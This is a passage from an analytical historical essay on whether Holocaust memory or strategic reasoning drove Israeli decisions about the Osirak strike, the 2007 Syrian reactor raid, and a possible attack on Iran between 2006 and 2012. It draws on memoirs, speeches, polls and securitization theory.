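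Ford gives more weight to Israel's strategic position. The country had little territory to absorb an attack, its neighbours had more than ten times its population, and the 1973 war had shaken its confidence in its army. No ally could offer an ironclad guarantee against nuclear attack. Under these conditions, and after years of failed diplomacy, most Israeli leaders might have reached Begin's conclusion. Ford sometimes relies on hindsight. He says Saddam's use of chemical weapons helped convince the Israelis, but the best-documented attacks came after 1981. He also quotes Nakdimon's judgement that the Holocaust shaped Begin "above all". The election due on 30 June fits either account. Ford calls domestic politics the "primary impetus" for the strike, while Nissim recalled that Begin feared a Labor government would shelve it.

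The strategic account explains the timing well. Begin postponed the raid when the technicians left and ordered it when start-up looked close. If dread alone had driven him, he probably would not have waited on the condition of the reactor. The strategic account is weaker at explaining why he wanted to bomb at all when people with the same information did not. American officials could be more patient because Iraq was not threatening Washington. But the heads of the Mossad and Military Intelligence lived within range of any Iraqi bomb and probably knew the evidence better than Begin did, and they still thought the raid was a mistake.

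Begin clearly required less certainty than they did, or worried less about the consequences. His view of the Holocaust explains this well, and Eitan's recollection supports that explanation. But Sharon and Eitan pressed for the raid just as hard, and neither had Begin's history. Both were born in Palestine and made their careers in the army. Soon after the raid, Eitan wrote to South Africa's defence minister of Israel's "iron determination" not to let "these crazy Arabs" have nuclear weapons, in a letter the Wilson Center has published. Someone who thought Iraq's rulers were mad could conclude that deterrence would fail without thinking they were Nazis.

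## Syria, 2007: a strike without public Holocaust language

Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, eight Israeli jets dropped about 17 tons of bombs on a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. The building housed al-Kibar, a nearly finished reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reports that the raid killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen. Begin had called a press conference after the Osirak strike, but Ehud Olmert, the prime minister in 2007, gave the public no explanation. Military censorship kept Israeli journalists from describing the decision until March 2018.

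Olmert had a practical reason to keep quiet. Psychologists who had profiled the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, for the Israeli army thought he might not retaliate if he could pretend that nothing had happened. A speech about preventing a second Holocaust would have made that pretence impossible, so Olmert's silence is weak evidence of what he believed. It does rule out the cynical explanation that he talked about survival to win votes, which he certainly needed. An official inquiry had just criticised his handling of the 2006 war in Lebanon against the armed movement Hezbollah, and his approval rating had fallen to 3 percent, according to Doran in *Red Light, Green Light*.

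### What Olmert said about survival

In early March 2007, Mossad agents in Vienna copied about three dozen photographs of the building's interior from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief. The photographs showed a near copy of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, a type suited to making plutonium for bombs. Olmert asked a small team of experts to check the material. The team concluded that the finished reactor would pose an existential threat and that Israel should destroy it without delay, according to *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022). Wertman interviewed Olmert and several of his colleagues and drew on Olmert's memoir.

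Olmert agreed because nobody could predict how Assad's regime would behave with a bomb, and because a nuclear-armed Syria would make the Middle East even less stable. The first reason is a weaker claim than Begin's, which was that Saddam would not hesitate to use a bomb. The second is an ordinary strategic worry.

Olmert does not seem to have seen Assad as a new Hitler. Weeks before Israel discovered the reactor, he had asked the Turkish prime minister to find out whether Assad would open secret peace talks. He asked again in October, after the raid, and indirect talks began the following February. Anyone who took the 1938 comparison seriously would have thought these approaches foolish. Olmert also relied on Assad to react cautiously to the bombing, so he probably did not regard him as a madman whom nothing could deter. He could still have expected Assad to ignore one quiet raid without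 trusting him, or whoever replaced him, with nuclear weapons for decades.

Olmert first wanted the United States to bomb the reactor. When President George W. Bush refused on 13 July and proposed diplomacy, Olmert replied, according to Wertman, that Israel "cannot live with a Syrian nuclear reactor". Bush remembered him calling it "something that hits at the very serious nerves of this country". The phrase may allude to Jewish history, but an Israeli leader could have said it about any grave danger.

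The two governments had the same evidence but applied different standards. The CIA was sure that the building was a reactor and could think of no civilian use for it. But it had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead, so it expressed only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons program. Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack on that basis. Olmert thought the reactor was enough. The difference fits Elkana's worry that talk of survival lowers the standard for using force, but Bush's standard was unusually high after he had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist.

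### Barak's case for waiting

Besides an American strike and Bush's diplomacy, the Israelis considered a large air raid, a smaller one and a ground attack by special forces. Olmert rejected diplomacy because he thought Assad would stall until the reactor was running. Israel's atomic energy committee estimated that bombing a running reactor could contaminate the Euphrates and endanger millions. Begin had made the same argument about bombing a hot reactor, but with a reference to Zyklon B. The army wanted to strike by September or October, partly so that any war with Syria would come before winter.

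Ehud Barak, a former prime minister and army chief, became defence minister in June. He had told Olmert in April that Israel must destroy the reactor. By his own account in *When Israel Struck Syria's Reactor* (Barak, 2022), on his first day he rejected both plans the armed forces showed him. One was a large raid that would probably destroy the reactor but might start a war, and the other was a quieter operation that might fail. Experts told him he had about three months, so he ordered better plans and kept the large raid ready in case the secret leaked.

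Most of the others wanted to attack within weeks, and the argument peaked in early August. At one cabinet meeting, Barak writes, Olmert and several ministers described a "doomsday scenario" in which a leak and a running reactor led irreversibly to a Syrian bomb, panicked Israelis fled abroad, and the state came close to collapse. Barak called this an exaggeration and asked whether, if Israel had found the reactor already running, people should "pack our belongings and flee to North Africa and East Europe?" Many Israeli families came from those places, so this question, which Barak used to calm people down, is probably the closest that any published account of the meetings comes to mentioning the history of Jewish persecution.

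Barak was defending himself against the charge that he had tried to avoid the operation, so he had reason to portray Olmert as panicky. Makovsky and Wertman both report that Barak went further than he admits and argued that Israel could safely bomb the reactor even after it started up. Olmert answered that Israel might have done so if it had discovered the reactor late, but that people would now blame it for missing the earlier chance. Amos Yadlin, the head of Military Intelligence, who had flown in the Osirak raid, warned that delay could be disastrous. The Mossad chief, Meir Dagan, twice warned of leaks.

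Some of the struggle was about rank and credit. On 1 August, General Ido Nehushtan, the army's head of planning, began to read out a recommendation for an early strike. Barak had not approved it, so he silenced Nehushtan. Olmert took the notes and read them aloud himself. Yadlin and others suspected Barak of waiting for the Lebanon inquiry's final report to bring Olmert down, so that he could order the raid and take the credit.

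At a meeting on 8 August, Olmert reviewed the advantages and disadvantages of a strike. He acknowledged that it could start a war but said that the existential threat justified the risk. Isaac Herzog, then a minister, remembered the meeting as the turning point. Barak still got most of the delay he wanted, and the quieter plans were ready by early September.

The security cabinet voted on 5 September. An American journalist had just asked the Israeli embassy in Washington about a Syrian reactor, so the army chief, Gabi Ashkenazi, urged an attack that night. He thought the chance of war was low. Olmert and Barak had amended the resolution by hand to state that the raid could lead to war. Every minister voted in favour except Avi Dichter, who abstained. He wanted the timing and method decided by the whole security cabinet rather than by Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni.

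### Looking for the Holocaust in the record

Makovsky, who spoke to about two dozen Israeli and American officials, does not report anyone mentioning the Holocaust, the Nazis or Munich in the 2007 deliberations, and neither do Wertman and Barak. Proto Thema's *Israel goes public on 2007 destruction of suspected Syrian reactor, warns region* (2018) quotes a technical passage from one of several intelligence reports that the army declassified in 2018. The report, dated 30 March 2007, states that Syria has set up "a nuclear reactor for the production of plutonium".

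This absence is only moderately good evidence, because nearly all the other evidence comes from later recollection. Participants may have left out remarks that seemed too ordinary to repeat, and the cabinet minutes will probably stay closed for decades. Some writers have made assumptions where the evidence is missing. Begin Center Diary's *Reviewing Begin's Decision to Bomb Iraq's Nuclear Facility* (2013) reprints a Foreign Policy article by Uri Sadot, who describes Begin's Holocaust trauma as ubiquitous among Israel's top leaders and then discusses the Syrian raid. He quotes Netanyahu on the subject but not Olmert.

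### Auschwitz and the air force

Holocaust memory was much more visible in the air force. On 4 September 2003, three Israeli F-15s returning from a Polish air show flew low over Auschwitz-Birkenau while about 200 Israeli soldiers held a ceremony on the ground. The lead pilot, Amir Eshel, read out a statement by radio that included a promise to be "the shield of the Jewish people" (O'Sullivan, *IAF Jets Fly Over Auschwitz*, 2003). The museum at the camp objected to what it called a "demonstration of Israel's military power" (Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum, *Overflight. F-15s over the Auschwitz II-Birkenau site*, 2003). Israel's ambassador replied that the flight was like a grandson saying farewell to his murdered grandmother.

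Two of the officers involved in the flight also had important roles in 2007. Eliezer Shkedi, who by then commanded the air force and planned the Syrian raid, had urged Eshel to ignore Polish objections to the flight. Shkedi's father had jumped from a train near Budapest in 1944, and the Nazis murdered the rest of his father's family at Auschwitz. The other officer, Nehushtan, was the general whom Barak silenced. He had led the delegation on the ground, and one evening in Poland he showed its members a presentation about the spring of 1944. He argued that the Allies controlled the air over Auschwitz and knew what was happening there, but did not bomb it while trains were bringing Hungary's Jews to the camp. *The story of Israel Air Force Flight 301* (Shavit, 2013) describes both men's parts in the flight.

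No published account shows Nehushtan or anyone else arguing in 2007 that the failure to act in 1944 was a reason to bomb the reactor. His account of 1944 could easily support that argument, since it describes a government that had the aircraft and the intelligence but failed to act. The recommendation he began to read in August was about striking before the reactor started up.

A photograph of the jets over the camp became famous in the armed forces. Shkedi gave out copies with the handwritten message "To remember, not to forget, to rely only on ourselves." Recipients included every squadron commander, the general staff, the heads of the security services and the prime minister. Shavit dates the distribution to April 2008, when Shkedi was leaving his post, seven months after the bombing. In his review of a book about the raid, Doran implies that the picture had helped to shape Israeli thinking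 before the attack, which this date does not support. By 2012 the picture was in hundreds of military offices, according to the journalist Yaakov Katz. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Olmert has one in his office, along with an F-16 control stick that the pilots who bombed the reactor gave him.

Shkedi's message makes it possible to apply Khong's test of whether an analogy favoured one option over the others. If the lesson of Auschwitz is that Jews can rely only on themselves, Israel should have bombed the reactor alone. Shkedi, Yadlin and most of the general staff preferred that option, though they may also have had professional reasons. Olmert, who had to decide, first asked Bush to have the United States bomb the reactor and turned to Israel's own air force only when Bush refused.

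Shkedi's family history did not make him reckless. He sketched the quieter plan for Barak on a paper napkin, and he told his pilots to avoid shooting down Syrian aircraft because part of their mission was to prevent a war. While in command, he also had the air force's history department compare the speeches of Iran's president with Hitler's, but Shavit mentions no similar comparison for Assad.

Haaretz's editorial *Israel should be more than Yad Vashem with an air force* (2013), prompted by Shavit's article, complained that dread of another Holocaust was "consciously and deliberately blended" into air force policy. (Yad Vashem is Israel's Holocaust memorial.) Shavit had asked Eshel, who commanded the air force by then, whether Iran's nuclear sites reminded him of the death camps. Eshel said no, because Israel was not in the situation of the 1930s or 1940s. His answer suggests that an officer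 can treat the photograph as close to sacred and still not see a current enemy in terms of the Holocaust.

### The acknowledgement of March 2018

Israel admitted the raid on 21 March 2018. The military said it had removed "an emerging existential threat to Israel and the region", according to the Oman Observer's *Israel admits Syrian ‘nuke reactor’ strike*. The chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, said Israel would not tolerate construction that could pose an existential threat, and called this the message of 1981 and 2007 and the message to future enemies, according to PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*. A week later he told an Israeli weekly that he had been thinking about how Iran, among others, would interpret the news, as The Algemeiner's *IDF Chief* (2018) reports. Netanyahu, by then prime minister, spoke of a consistent policy of keeping nuclear weapons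 from Israel's enemies. News reports of these statements quote no reference to the Holocaust.

Shkedi, by then retired, made the connection himself two days later. In Israel Hayom's *We can only rely on ourselves* (2018), he said that the raid was part of the message on his photograph and served "to ensure that what happened in the past never happens again". He also recalled feeling in March 2007 that the reactor was "truly existential". He may well have felt that at the time, but he was speaking a decade later, when the photograph had become a national symbol.

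When Israeli officials spoke of an existential threat in 2018, they were largely addressing Iran, so their statements are poor evidence of why Israel bombed Syria. But they probably didn't invent the existential framing that year. In court in 2011, while the raid was still secret in Israel, Olmert referred obliquely to information of unprecedented weight "at the existential level". Wertman's interviews date the same judgement to March 2007, though he conducted them after Israel had acknowledged the raid.

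Part of the later justification was clearly new, because it relied on an event seven years after the strike. In 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured the area around Deir ez-Zor. According to Macmillan's *Saving the Country*, the introduction to Katz's book on the raid, Olmert saw this as vindication and imagined the group with a nuclear capability.

### Persuasion in private

A prime minister evidently can bomb a reactor without persuading the public that it faces annihilation, but he does have to persuade somebody. Wertman and Kaunert (2022), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, distinguish a legal audience, whose consent the law requires, from a political audience, whose support the leader considers essential. Olmert's legal audience was the security cabinet, and his political audience was Washington, where he needed Bush not to object. Begin had not sought American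 consent to the Osirak raid, and neither prime minister told the voters beforehand.

In the cabinet, however, Olmert had little need to argue for destroying the reactor. Barak had said "We must destroy it" as soon as he heard about it, and the ministers argued only about when and how. They may have shared a conviction, formed partly by the Holocaust, that was so familiar nobody needed to mention it. That would explain why they agreed so quickly, but it is hard to test, because both speeches about the Holocaust and silence about it would count as evidence. The ministers also had more ordinary reasons to agree. Israel had photographs of a secret plutonium reactor in a hostile neighbouring state, and the Osirak raid had set a precedent.

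The two cabinet votes also fit badly with the claim that Holocaust language shuts down dissent. Six ministers reportedly voted against a raid on Osirak in October 1980 under Begin, who spoke of the Holocaust constantly, but none voted against the strike on Syria in 2007. The difference in evidence probably explains the votes better. Begin's ministers were judging what Iraq might do with a French-supplied reactor that international inspectors visited, while Olmert's had pictures of a reactor that Syria had hidden from inspectors.

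## Iran, 2006–2012: the 1938 comparison and a strike not made

Olmert bombed Syria's reactor without telling the public, whereas Israeli leaders warned for years of annihilation by Iran but did not attack. Between 2010 and 2012 they came close enough to attacking to alarm their own generals and spy chiefs. Benjamin Netanyahu led the warnings, first as leader of the opposition and from 2009 as prime minister, with Ehud Barak as his defence minister.

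Iran was enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb, and the same centrifuges can make both. Iran said its program was only for civilian use. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, its president from 2005, called for the end of Israel and denied that the Holocaust had happened. In December 2006 his government held a conference on the subject.

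### "It's 1938"

On 13 November 2006, Netanyahu told about 5,000 delegates at a meeting of North American Jewish leaders in Los Angeles that it was 1938 and Iran was Germany. He repeated the line at least four times and ended by reading remarks Churchill wrote in 1935, according to My Jewish Learning's *Bibi Speaks* (2006).

Netanyahu said of Ahmadinejad that when a man promises to wipe you out, you should "believe him and stop him", according to Jewish Journal's *GA News* (2006). He argued that concessions would be useless because Ahmadinejad would pursue his plans even if Israel met every Palestinian demand or disappeared. He also claimed that Iran was more dangerous than Germany had been, because Hitler went to war before trying to build an atomic bomb, whereas Ahmadinejad would get the bomb first.

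Netanyahu asked other nations to support President Bush's pledge that Iran would not get nuclear weapons, even though Munich, where great powers abandoned a small country, might suggest that Israel must act alone. The next day he told Army Radio that Israel must do everything to hold Bush to his promises, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's goals are global* (2006).

Other Israelis shared Netanyahu's alarm. Olmert (2006), in *Speech to the United Jewish Communities General assembly in Los Angeles*, told the same delegates a day later that letting Iran obtain nuclear weapons would be "an unbearable sin to future generations". The novelist Aharon Appelfeld, who had survived the Holocaust as a boy, said that for the first time since coming to Israel he felt "a real existential danger". The South China Morning Post's *Weighing up the risks of a second Holocaust*, which quoted him, also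 reported that Bush had told the French president he would "understand it" if Israel attacked Iran. Many Israelis heard this as a hint that the United States would rather not attack Iran itself.

Netanyahu said in Los Angeles that Iran's program called for 25 nuclear weapons a year. That part of his forecast was badly wrong. Six years later, by his own account at the United Nations, Iran did not have enough highly enriched uranium for a single weapon.

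### The letters of 1944

Netanyahu invoked the Holocaust most elaborately on 5 March 2012, before 13,000 people at the annual conference of AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby in Washington. President Obama had spoken there the day before and repeated that his policy was to prevent an Iranian bomb, not to contain a nuclear-armed Iran.

Netanyahu (2012), in *PM Netanyahu at AIPAC Conf 2012*, said that critics expected an attack on Iran to be ineffective and to provoke "even more vindictive" retaliation. He said he had read these arguments before, in letters he kept in his desk. In 1944 the World Jewish Congress had asked the US War Department to bomb the gas chambers and crematoria at Auschwitz and the railway lines leading there. Assistant Secretary of War John J. McCloy refused, Israel National News recounts. McCloy wrote that a raid would divert aircraft from more important operations, that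 its effect was doubtful and that it "might provoke even more vindictive action by the Germans". Netanyahu asked his audience to consider what could have been more vindictive than the Holocaust.

McCloy's last objection, about German retaliation, was absurd because the Germans were already murdering every Jew they could reach. Iran was not doing that in 2012, and an attack might provoke Iran and Hezbollah into firing thousands of missiles at Israeli cities. By reading out McCloy's letter, Netanyahu made two ordinary military questions, whether a raid would work and what the enemy would do next, sound like excuses for abandoning the Jews. He also simplified the history. Leon Kubowitzki, the World Jewish Congress official who wrote to McCloy, was forwarding an appeal from a Czechoslovak exile. Weeks earlier, Kubowitzki had himself argued against bombing the camp because its Jewish prisoners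 would be the first to die.

Netanyahu inferred Iran's intentions from its conduct. He said that a country that built underground nuclear plants and long-range missiles and put up with crippling sanctions was not doing it for medical research. This conduct is reasonable evidence that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb. To argue that a nuclear Iran threatened Israel with annihilation, he relied on the regime's record of terrorism and threats. He said that responsible leaders should not "bet the security of their countries" on such a regime's restraint, but he did not acknowledge that an attack would also have been a bet.

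Netanyahu said that Israel had waited for diplomacy and then for sanctions, and that "none of us can afford to wait much longer". He was ambiguous about outside help, probably on purpose, and an American listener could hear either gratitude or a warning. He said that 2012 was not 1944 and that the American government was different now, but also that Jews must be "masters of the fate of our very survival" and that Israel must always be able to defend itself by itself.

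Opposition politicians in Israel attacked the speech within a day. Zahava Gal-On, leader of the left-wing party Meretz, said that "not every enemy is Hitler and not every problem is Auschwitz", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Opposition blasts PM's Holocaust comparisons* (2012). In 1981 Begin's opponents had mostly avoided this argument and criticized his timing, intelligence and tone instead, but they were responding to a raid that had just succeeded rather than to a speech.

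### The bomb drawing

At the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2012, Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a round bomb with a fuse and drew a red line across its neck. He divided the making of a bomb's explosive core into three stages: low, medium and high enrichment (Netanyahu, 2012, *PM Netanyahu Speech to the UN General Assembly in New York*). He said Iran had finished the first stage, was well into the second, and would finish it "by next spring, at most by next summer". After that, it would need only months or weeks to have enough material for one bomb. He wanted the world to stop Iran before it completed the second stage.

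He said the line had to come this early because Iran could build a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, and intelligence agencies would probably never find it. They had already missed an enrichment plant under a mountain near Qom for more than two years. Enrichment plants were the only installations that other countries could "definitely see and credibly target". Like Begin's case for bombing Osirak before it was fueled, this argument placed the last chance to act well before anyone could prove that a weapon was being built.

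However, Netanyahu's evidence at the UN was better than Begin's. He said his figures came from IAEA reports that anyone could read online. Begin had relied on a quotation that his own officials could not trace.

Netanyahu also changed the historical comparison. In Los Angeles, he had presented Hitler as an enemy who could only be believed and stopped. At the UN, he said that clear red lines in the 1930s would have stopped Nazi aggression and might have prevented the Second World War. He predicted that Iran would back down too, as it had when the United States warned it against closing the Strait of Hormuz. Minutes earlier, he had said that deterrence might not work on Iran's leaders once they had nuclear weapons. These claims are compatible if a regime that is cautious while weak can become reckless once armed. But if Netanyahu expected Iran to yield to a warning, he had a reason to issue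 one and wait.

The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for ‘Clear Red Line’ on Iran* reported that Netanyahu seemed to have pulled back from threatening an imminent attack. He had given Iran until the following summer and said he was confident Israel and the United States could find a way forward together.

### A frightened public that did not want to attack alone

The political scientist Amir Lupovici, in *Securitization climax* (2016), uses the title phrase for cases in which leaders take an issue the public already regards as a threat to survival and use dramatic means to push it to a new peak, so as to justify harsher measures than those already in place. In his account, Israeli leaders had successfully presented Iran's nuclear project as such a threat since the 1990s, and the issue reached its new peak under Netanyahu's second government, from 2009 to 2013, above all in 2012.

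The concept fits the letters and the cartoon bomb well. It also helps explain why a prime minister would keep telling people something most of them believed. In April 2012, 74 percent of Israelis said a nuclear-armed Iran would be an existential threat and 22 percent said it would not, according to a series of surveys in Jewish Virtual Library's *Israeli Public Opinion Polls* (2013). But in the same series, 63 percent opposed a unilateral attack in February and 66 percent in July. In a Jerusalem Post poll in April, 45 percent were in favour and 40 percent were opposed.

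In a survey of 500 Israelis by Telhami (2012), *Israeli Public Opinion Survey*, only 19 percent favoured striking Iran without American support, another 42 percent favoured striking if Israel had at least that support, and 34 percent opposed any strike. In a March poll, reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, 65 percent of Jewish Israelis agreed that living with the threat of an Iranian bomb would harm Israel more than attacking would. A confidant of Netanyahu headed the think tank that commissioned the poll, and the question was leading.

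Most Israelis accepted Netanyahu's description of the danger but rejected the measure he appeared to be preparing. He had succeeded under Buzan and Wæver's 2003 definition, which requires only a shared belief that makes a call for emergency measures possible, but not under the stricter standard that the emergency measure must follow, at least as far as bombing was concerned. Many people did not think a strike would happen. They reasoned that leaders would not talk so openly about a real plan, according to The Forward's *Israelis Fear Iran, But Don’t Want Solo Strike*.

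### The security chiefs

The most damaging opposition came from well-informed people with reputations for toughness. One was Meir Dagan, who ran the Mossad until January 2011 and directed a covert campaign against Iran's nuclear program. A few months after leaving, he called an Israeli attack at that time "the stupidest thing I have ever heard of". He warned that it might ignite a regional war and said a window of about three years remained, according to *Striking Iran* (2012).

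Dagan thought about the Holocaust as much as Netanyahu did. He kept a photograph on the wall of his Mossad office that showed his grandfather kneeling before Nazi soldiers in the Polish town of Łuków shortly before they shot him. He showed it to agents he was sending on missions and told visitors that he looked at it and vowed that such a thing would never happen again. He gave this as the reason for his life's work. Yet he had concluded from the same memory that Israel should sabotage and delay Iran's nuclear program and keep war as a last resort, and after he retired, he campaigned against the attack that Netanyahu was justifying with the letters about Auschwitz. His case suggests that Holocaust memory does not regularly lead people to favor air strikes.

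Yuval Diskin, who headed Israel's internal security service, the Shin Bet, until 2011, was harsher. In April 2012 he told a public meeting in Kfar Saba that he had no faith in a prime minister and defence minister who made decisions out of "messianic feelings". He said they were misleading people into thinking that an attack would stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, when many experts believed it would speed up Iran's work on one. Netanyahu's associates answered that Diskin was bitter because he had not become head of the Mossad.

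Serving officers spoke too, more carefully. In an interview with Haaretz that same week, the army chief, Benny Gantz, said that Iran was moving step by step towards a position from which it could decide to build a bomb but had not yet decided. He did not expect it to, because he thought that its leaders were "very rational people". He added that such a capability would still be dangerous in the hands of Islamic fundamentalists, who might calculate differently at some moment. (The wider argument over whether Iran could be deterred became more important after 2013.)

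Several senior officials rejected the word "existential." Haaretz reported in October 2007 that Tzipi Livni, then foreign minister, had said in closed discussions that year that an Iranian bomb would not threaten Israel's existence, and had complained that Olmert was playing on the public's most basic fears. In September she had been one of the three people who set the timing of the raid on Syria. Tamir Pardo, Dagan's successor at the Mossad, told a gathering of ambassadors in December 2011 that people used the word "existential" too freely. If an Iranian bomb really meant the end of Israel, he said, Israelis would have to close up shop and go home. Barak had made nearly the same joke to the cabinet about Syria.

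In September 2009 Barak told the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that he was not among those who saw Iran as an existential issue, because Israel was strong enough to defend itself. Yet over the next three years he argued for an attack at least as hard as Netanyahu did. His main argument was that Iran was moving centrifuges into Fordow, the plant under the mountain near Qom, where Israeli bombs could not reach them. Once enough of them were there, Iran would be in what he called a "zone of immunity", and Israel would have to rely on the Americans, who had bigger bombs. This argument does not depend on the comparison with 1938. Barak seems to have lowered the standard for using force a long way because of how deep Israeli bombs could reach and how little time was left.

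All this counts heavily against the idea that talk of annihilation shuts down debate. *Striking Iran* describes the Israeli debate of 2012 as unprecedented and vociferous. It does find serious flaws in how Israel makes security decisions, but traces them to the country's difficult surroundings, its electoral system and its bureaucracy. Some insiders thought there was too much debate. Benny Begin, whose father Menachem had ordered the bombing of Osirak, was a minister in the small forum that dealt with Iran. He called the public discussion "utterly irresponsible", according to The Forward's *Should Israelis Debate War With Iran?*. Press reports nevertheless put him among the ministers who opposed an attack.

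### Why no order came

Israel seems to have made several separate decisions not to strike Iran, and most of what is known about them comes from men defending their own roles.

In 2010, according to the Israeli television program Uvda, Netanyahu and Barak ordered the armed forces onto the level of alert that precedes an attack. Dagan and the army chief, Gabi Ashkenazi, resisted. Dagan reportedly said that a handful of ministers were about to make an illegal decision, since only the full security cabinet could take Israel to war. Barak, however, recalled Ashkenazi telling them that the army was not yet capable of the operation.

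By 2011 Gantz had replaced Ashkenazi and, according to Barak, confirmed that the army could carry out a strike. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak told his biographers that he and Netanyahu had expected a majority in the forum of eight senior ministers, but that two of them, Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, withdrew their support after hearing about the difficulties and the likely losses. In 2012, Barak said, the planned date clashed with a joint exercise with American forces, and he did not want to embarrass Washington by attacking while its troops were in Israel.

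The Americans had been working to prevent an attack all along. At a conference in Washington in December 2011, the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, stressed that Israel must work with the United States on Iran (Shalom, 2011, *Israeli-American Strategic Coordination regarding an Israeli Operation against Iran*). He also said a strike would delay the program by a year or two at best. In August 2012 the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, General Martin Dempsey, said he did not want to be "complicit" if Israel attacked. American intelligence agencies, like Gantz, believed that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. According to Majalla's *Obama and the Persian Dilemma*, Obama bypassed Netanyahu by strengthening ties with Israel's security establishment, where opposition to a strike was growing.

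Allison and Feldman (2012) concluded from this in *Why Netanyahu Backed Down* that the United States gets Israel's cooperation when it shows its commitment to Israel's security and also states its own interests plainly and repeatedly. Close contact between the two countries' security officials helps keep policy steady when their leaders disagree.

A raid on Iran might also have achieved little. Osirak and al-Kibar were single buildings above ground, but Iran had several sites, some of them buried, and thousands of engineers who knew how to rebuild. The Congressional Research Service's report *Israel* said it was unclear how a strike would affect Iran's chances of eventually getting the bomb. Senior Israeli officers privately feared another unsatisfactory war like the one in Lebanon in 2006.

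Iran also made the question less urgent. In October 2012 Barak told The Daily Telegraph that Iran had diverted more than a third of its medium-enriched uranium to civilian use, which delayed the decision by eight to ten months. This may explain the later date in Netanyahu's UN speech better than a change in his views.

It is hard to say which of these obstacles mattered most, but several depended on the American one. The ministers and generals doubted that Israel could do lasting damage by itself, and the public wanted American backing. If Obama had offered to help, much of the opposition might have disappeared. Begin had overruled his intelligence chiefs in 1981, but eight aircraft could destroy his target.

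Khong tests whether leaders choose the option their analogy favours, and in this case Israel's leaders clearly did not. The lesson of the 1944 letters is that Jews should stop listening to the Americans when they say a raid is impractical and might make things worse. The Americans raised both objections to a strike on Iran in 2012, and the Israeli government heeded them.

### Counting the speeches

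The most thorough study of Netanyahu's campaign is Leslie's (2019) SOAS doctoral thesis, *Fear and Insecurity*, which combines securitization theory with work on populism. Leslie argues that Netanyahu presented Iran as a moral enemy, kept Israel in a permanent state of crisis, and offered himself as the only leader able to save it, while treating doubters as people who had set themselves apart from the nation. Leslie calls this "populist securitization".

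He worked from speeches, cabinet minutes, parliamentary transcripts and interviews, though few officials would speak to him on the record. He also built a timeline of the conflict from The Jerusalem Post's archive for 1989 to 2015 and ran Netanyahu's speeches through text-analysis software. Most of his press material was in English, and the Post leans right. He defends his choice of sources by arguing that Netanyahu aimed much of his message at foreign and English-speaking audiences. That is fair for a study of the message, but it makes the thesis weaker on how ordinary Hebrew-speaking Israelis received it.

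Leslie counted 17 occasions on which Olmert made public statements about Iran between 2006 and 2009, and 127 for Netanyahu between 2009 and 2015. Netanyahu's period was about twice as long, so the yearly rate roughly tripled. Netanyahu addressed the subject 40 times in 2013, more than double the figure for 2012, which was the year of the letters, the cartoon bomb and the peak Lupovici identified. Both findings can be right, since Lupovici is concerned with drama and Leslie with frequency. But Netanyahu evidently talked about Iran most often when diplomacy was under way, and much less often in the year when he was supposedly closest to bombing it.

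### Belief, votes or leverage

The dispute over Netanyahu's motives mixes two separate questions, whether he believed Iran was preparing a second Holocaust and whether he meant to attack. He could have believed his comparison of Iran to Germany in 1938 and still have been bluffing about a strike, hoping to get a stronger country to attack instead.

Those who think Netanyahu was sincere about the danger can point out that he had been giving the same warning since the 1990s, when few people wanted to hear it. His former adviser Eyal Arad, whom Leslie quotes, said he had "a messianic notion of himself" and was convinced that Jews could never trust outsiders to protect them. In a private talk in May 2012, Netanyahu reportedly said that Iranian retaliation would be better than "an atom bomb over our head". The remark reached the press within days, though, and he may have expected it to.

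A second group of writers looks to domestic politics. Leslie argues that Iran distracted Israelis from the Palestinian question, which divided them, and strengthened a prime minister whose party had come second in the 2009 election. *Construcción de la «amenaza existencial» y securitización del programa nuclear Iraní* (2023) goes further and treats the narrative of existential threat as one strategy in a competition between elites for power. Netanyahu could benefit from the talk, even though most voters did not want the strike. But this approach does not easily explain dissenters such as Dagan and Diskin, who belonged to the same elite and gained little by telling the public to calm down.

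The third view is that Netanyahu's warnings were aimed at the White House. Sobelman (2018), in *Restraining an Ally*, argues that Israel feared becoming dependent on the United States for defence against Iran and, to gain leverage, led Washington to infer that an Israeli attack might be imminent. Sobelman later told The Forward that coercion can also mean speeding up something that would have happened anyway. If that was the aim, it partly worked. In 2011 and 2012 the United States and the European Union imposed their toughest sanctions yet, including measures against Iran's oil exports and its access to international banking.

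The strongest evidence that the threat was a bluff is how public the campaign was. Begin and Olmert both kept their plans secret because surprise protected the pilots, and a government about to bomb a defended country does not usually discuss it publicly for two years. However, Dagan and Ashkenazi took the 2010 orders seriously enough to resist them, and Olmert later accused Netanyahu of wasting about 11 billion shekels (then some three billion dollars) preparing for an attack that never came. This evidence does not rule out a bluff, since a good one would also require real preparations and worried generals.

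Netanyahu's tone is also a poor guide to whether he meant the comparison. *Bibi Then and Now* (2009), in the Los Angeles newspaper Jewish Journal, describes him speaking as prime minister to the same organisation where he had made the 1938 comparison three years earlier. The writer thought he sounded like a different man. The change might show that the earlier rhetoric was for effect, or that prime ministers have to be more careful than opposition leaders. Only two months before the later speech, he had compared Iran with the Nazis at the UN.

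Leslie emphasizes leaked intelligence documents, which he says show Netanyahu speeding up the timetable for an Iranian bomb while his own agencies believed that Iran was not building one. In the best known of these, a cable from October 2012, a few weeks after the UN speech, the Mossad stated that Iran was not carrying out the activity needed to produce weapons. But Netanyahu had talked in that speech about Iran's stock of enriched uranium and had not claimed that Iran was assembling a warhead. In the same cable, the Mossad also said that Iran was working on enrichment in ways that would shorten the time to a bomb. The documents show a difference of emphasis and do not prove that Netanyahu lied. Leslie leaves open whether he was sincere or posturing.

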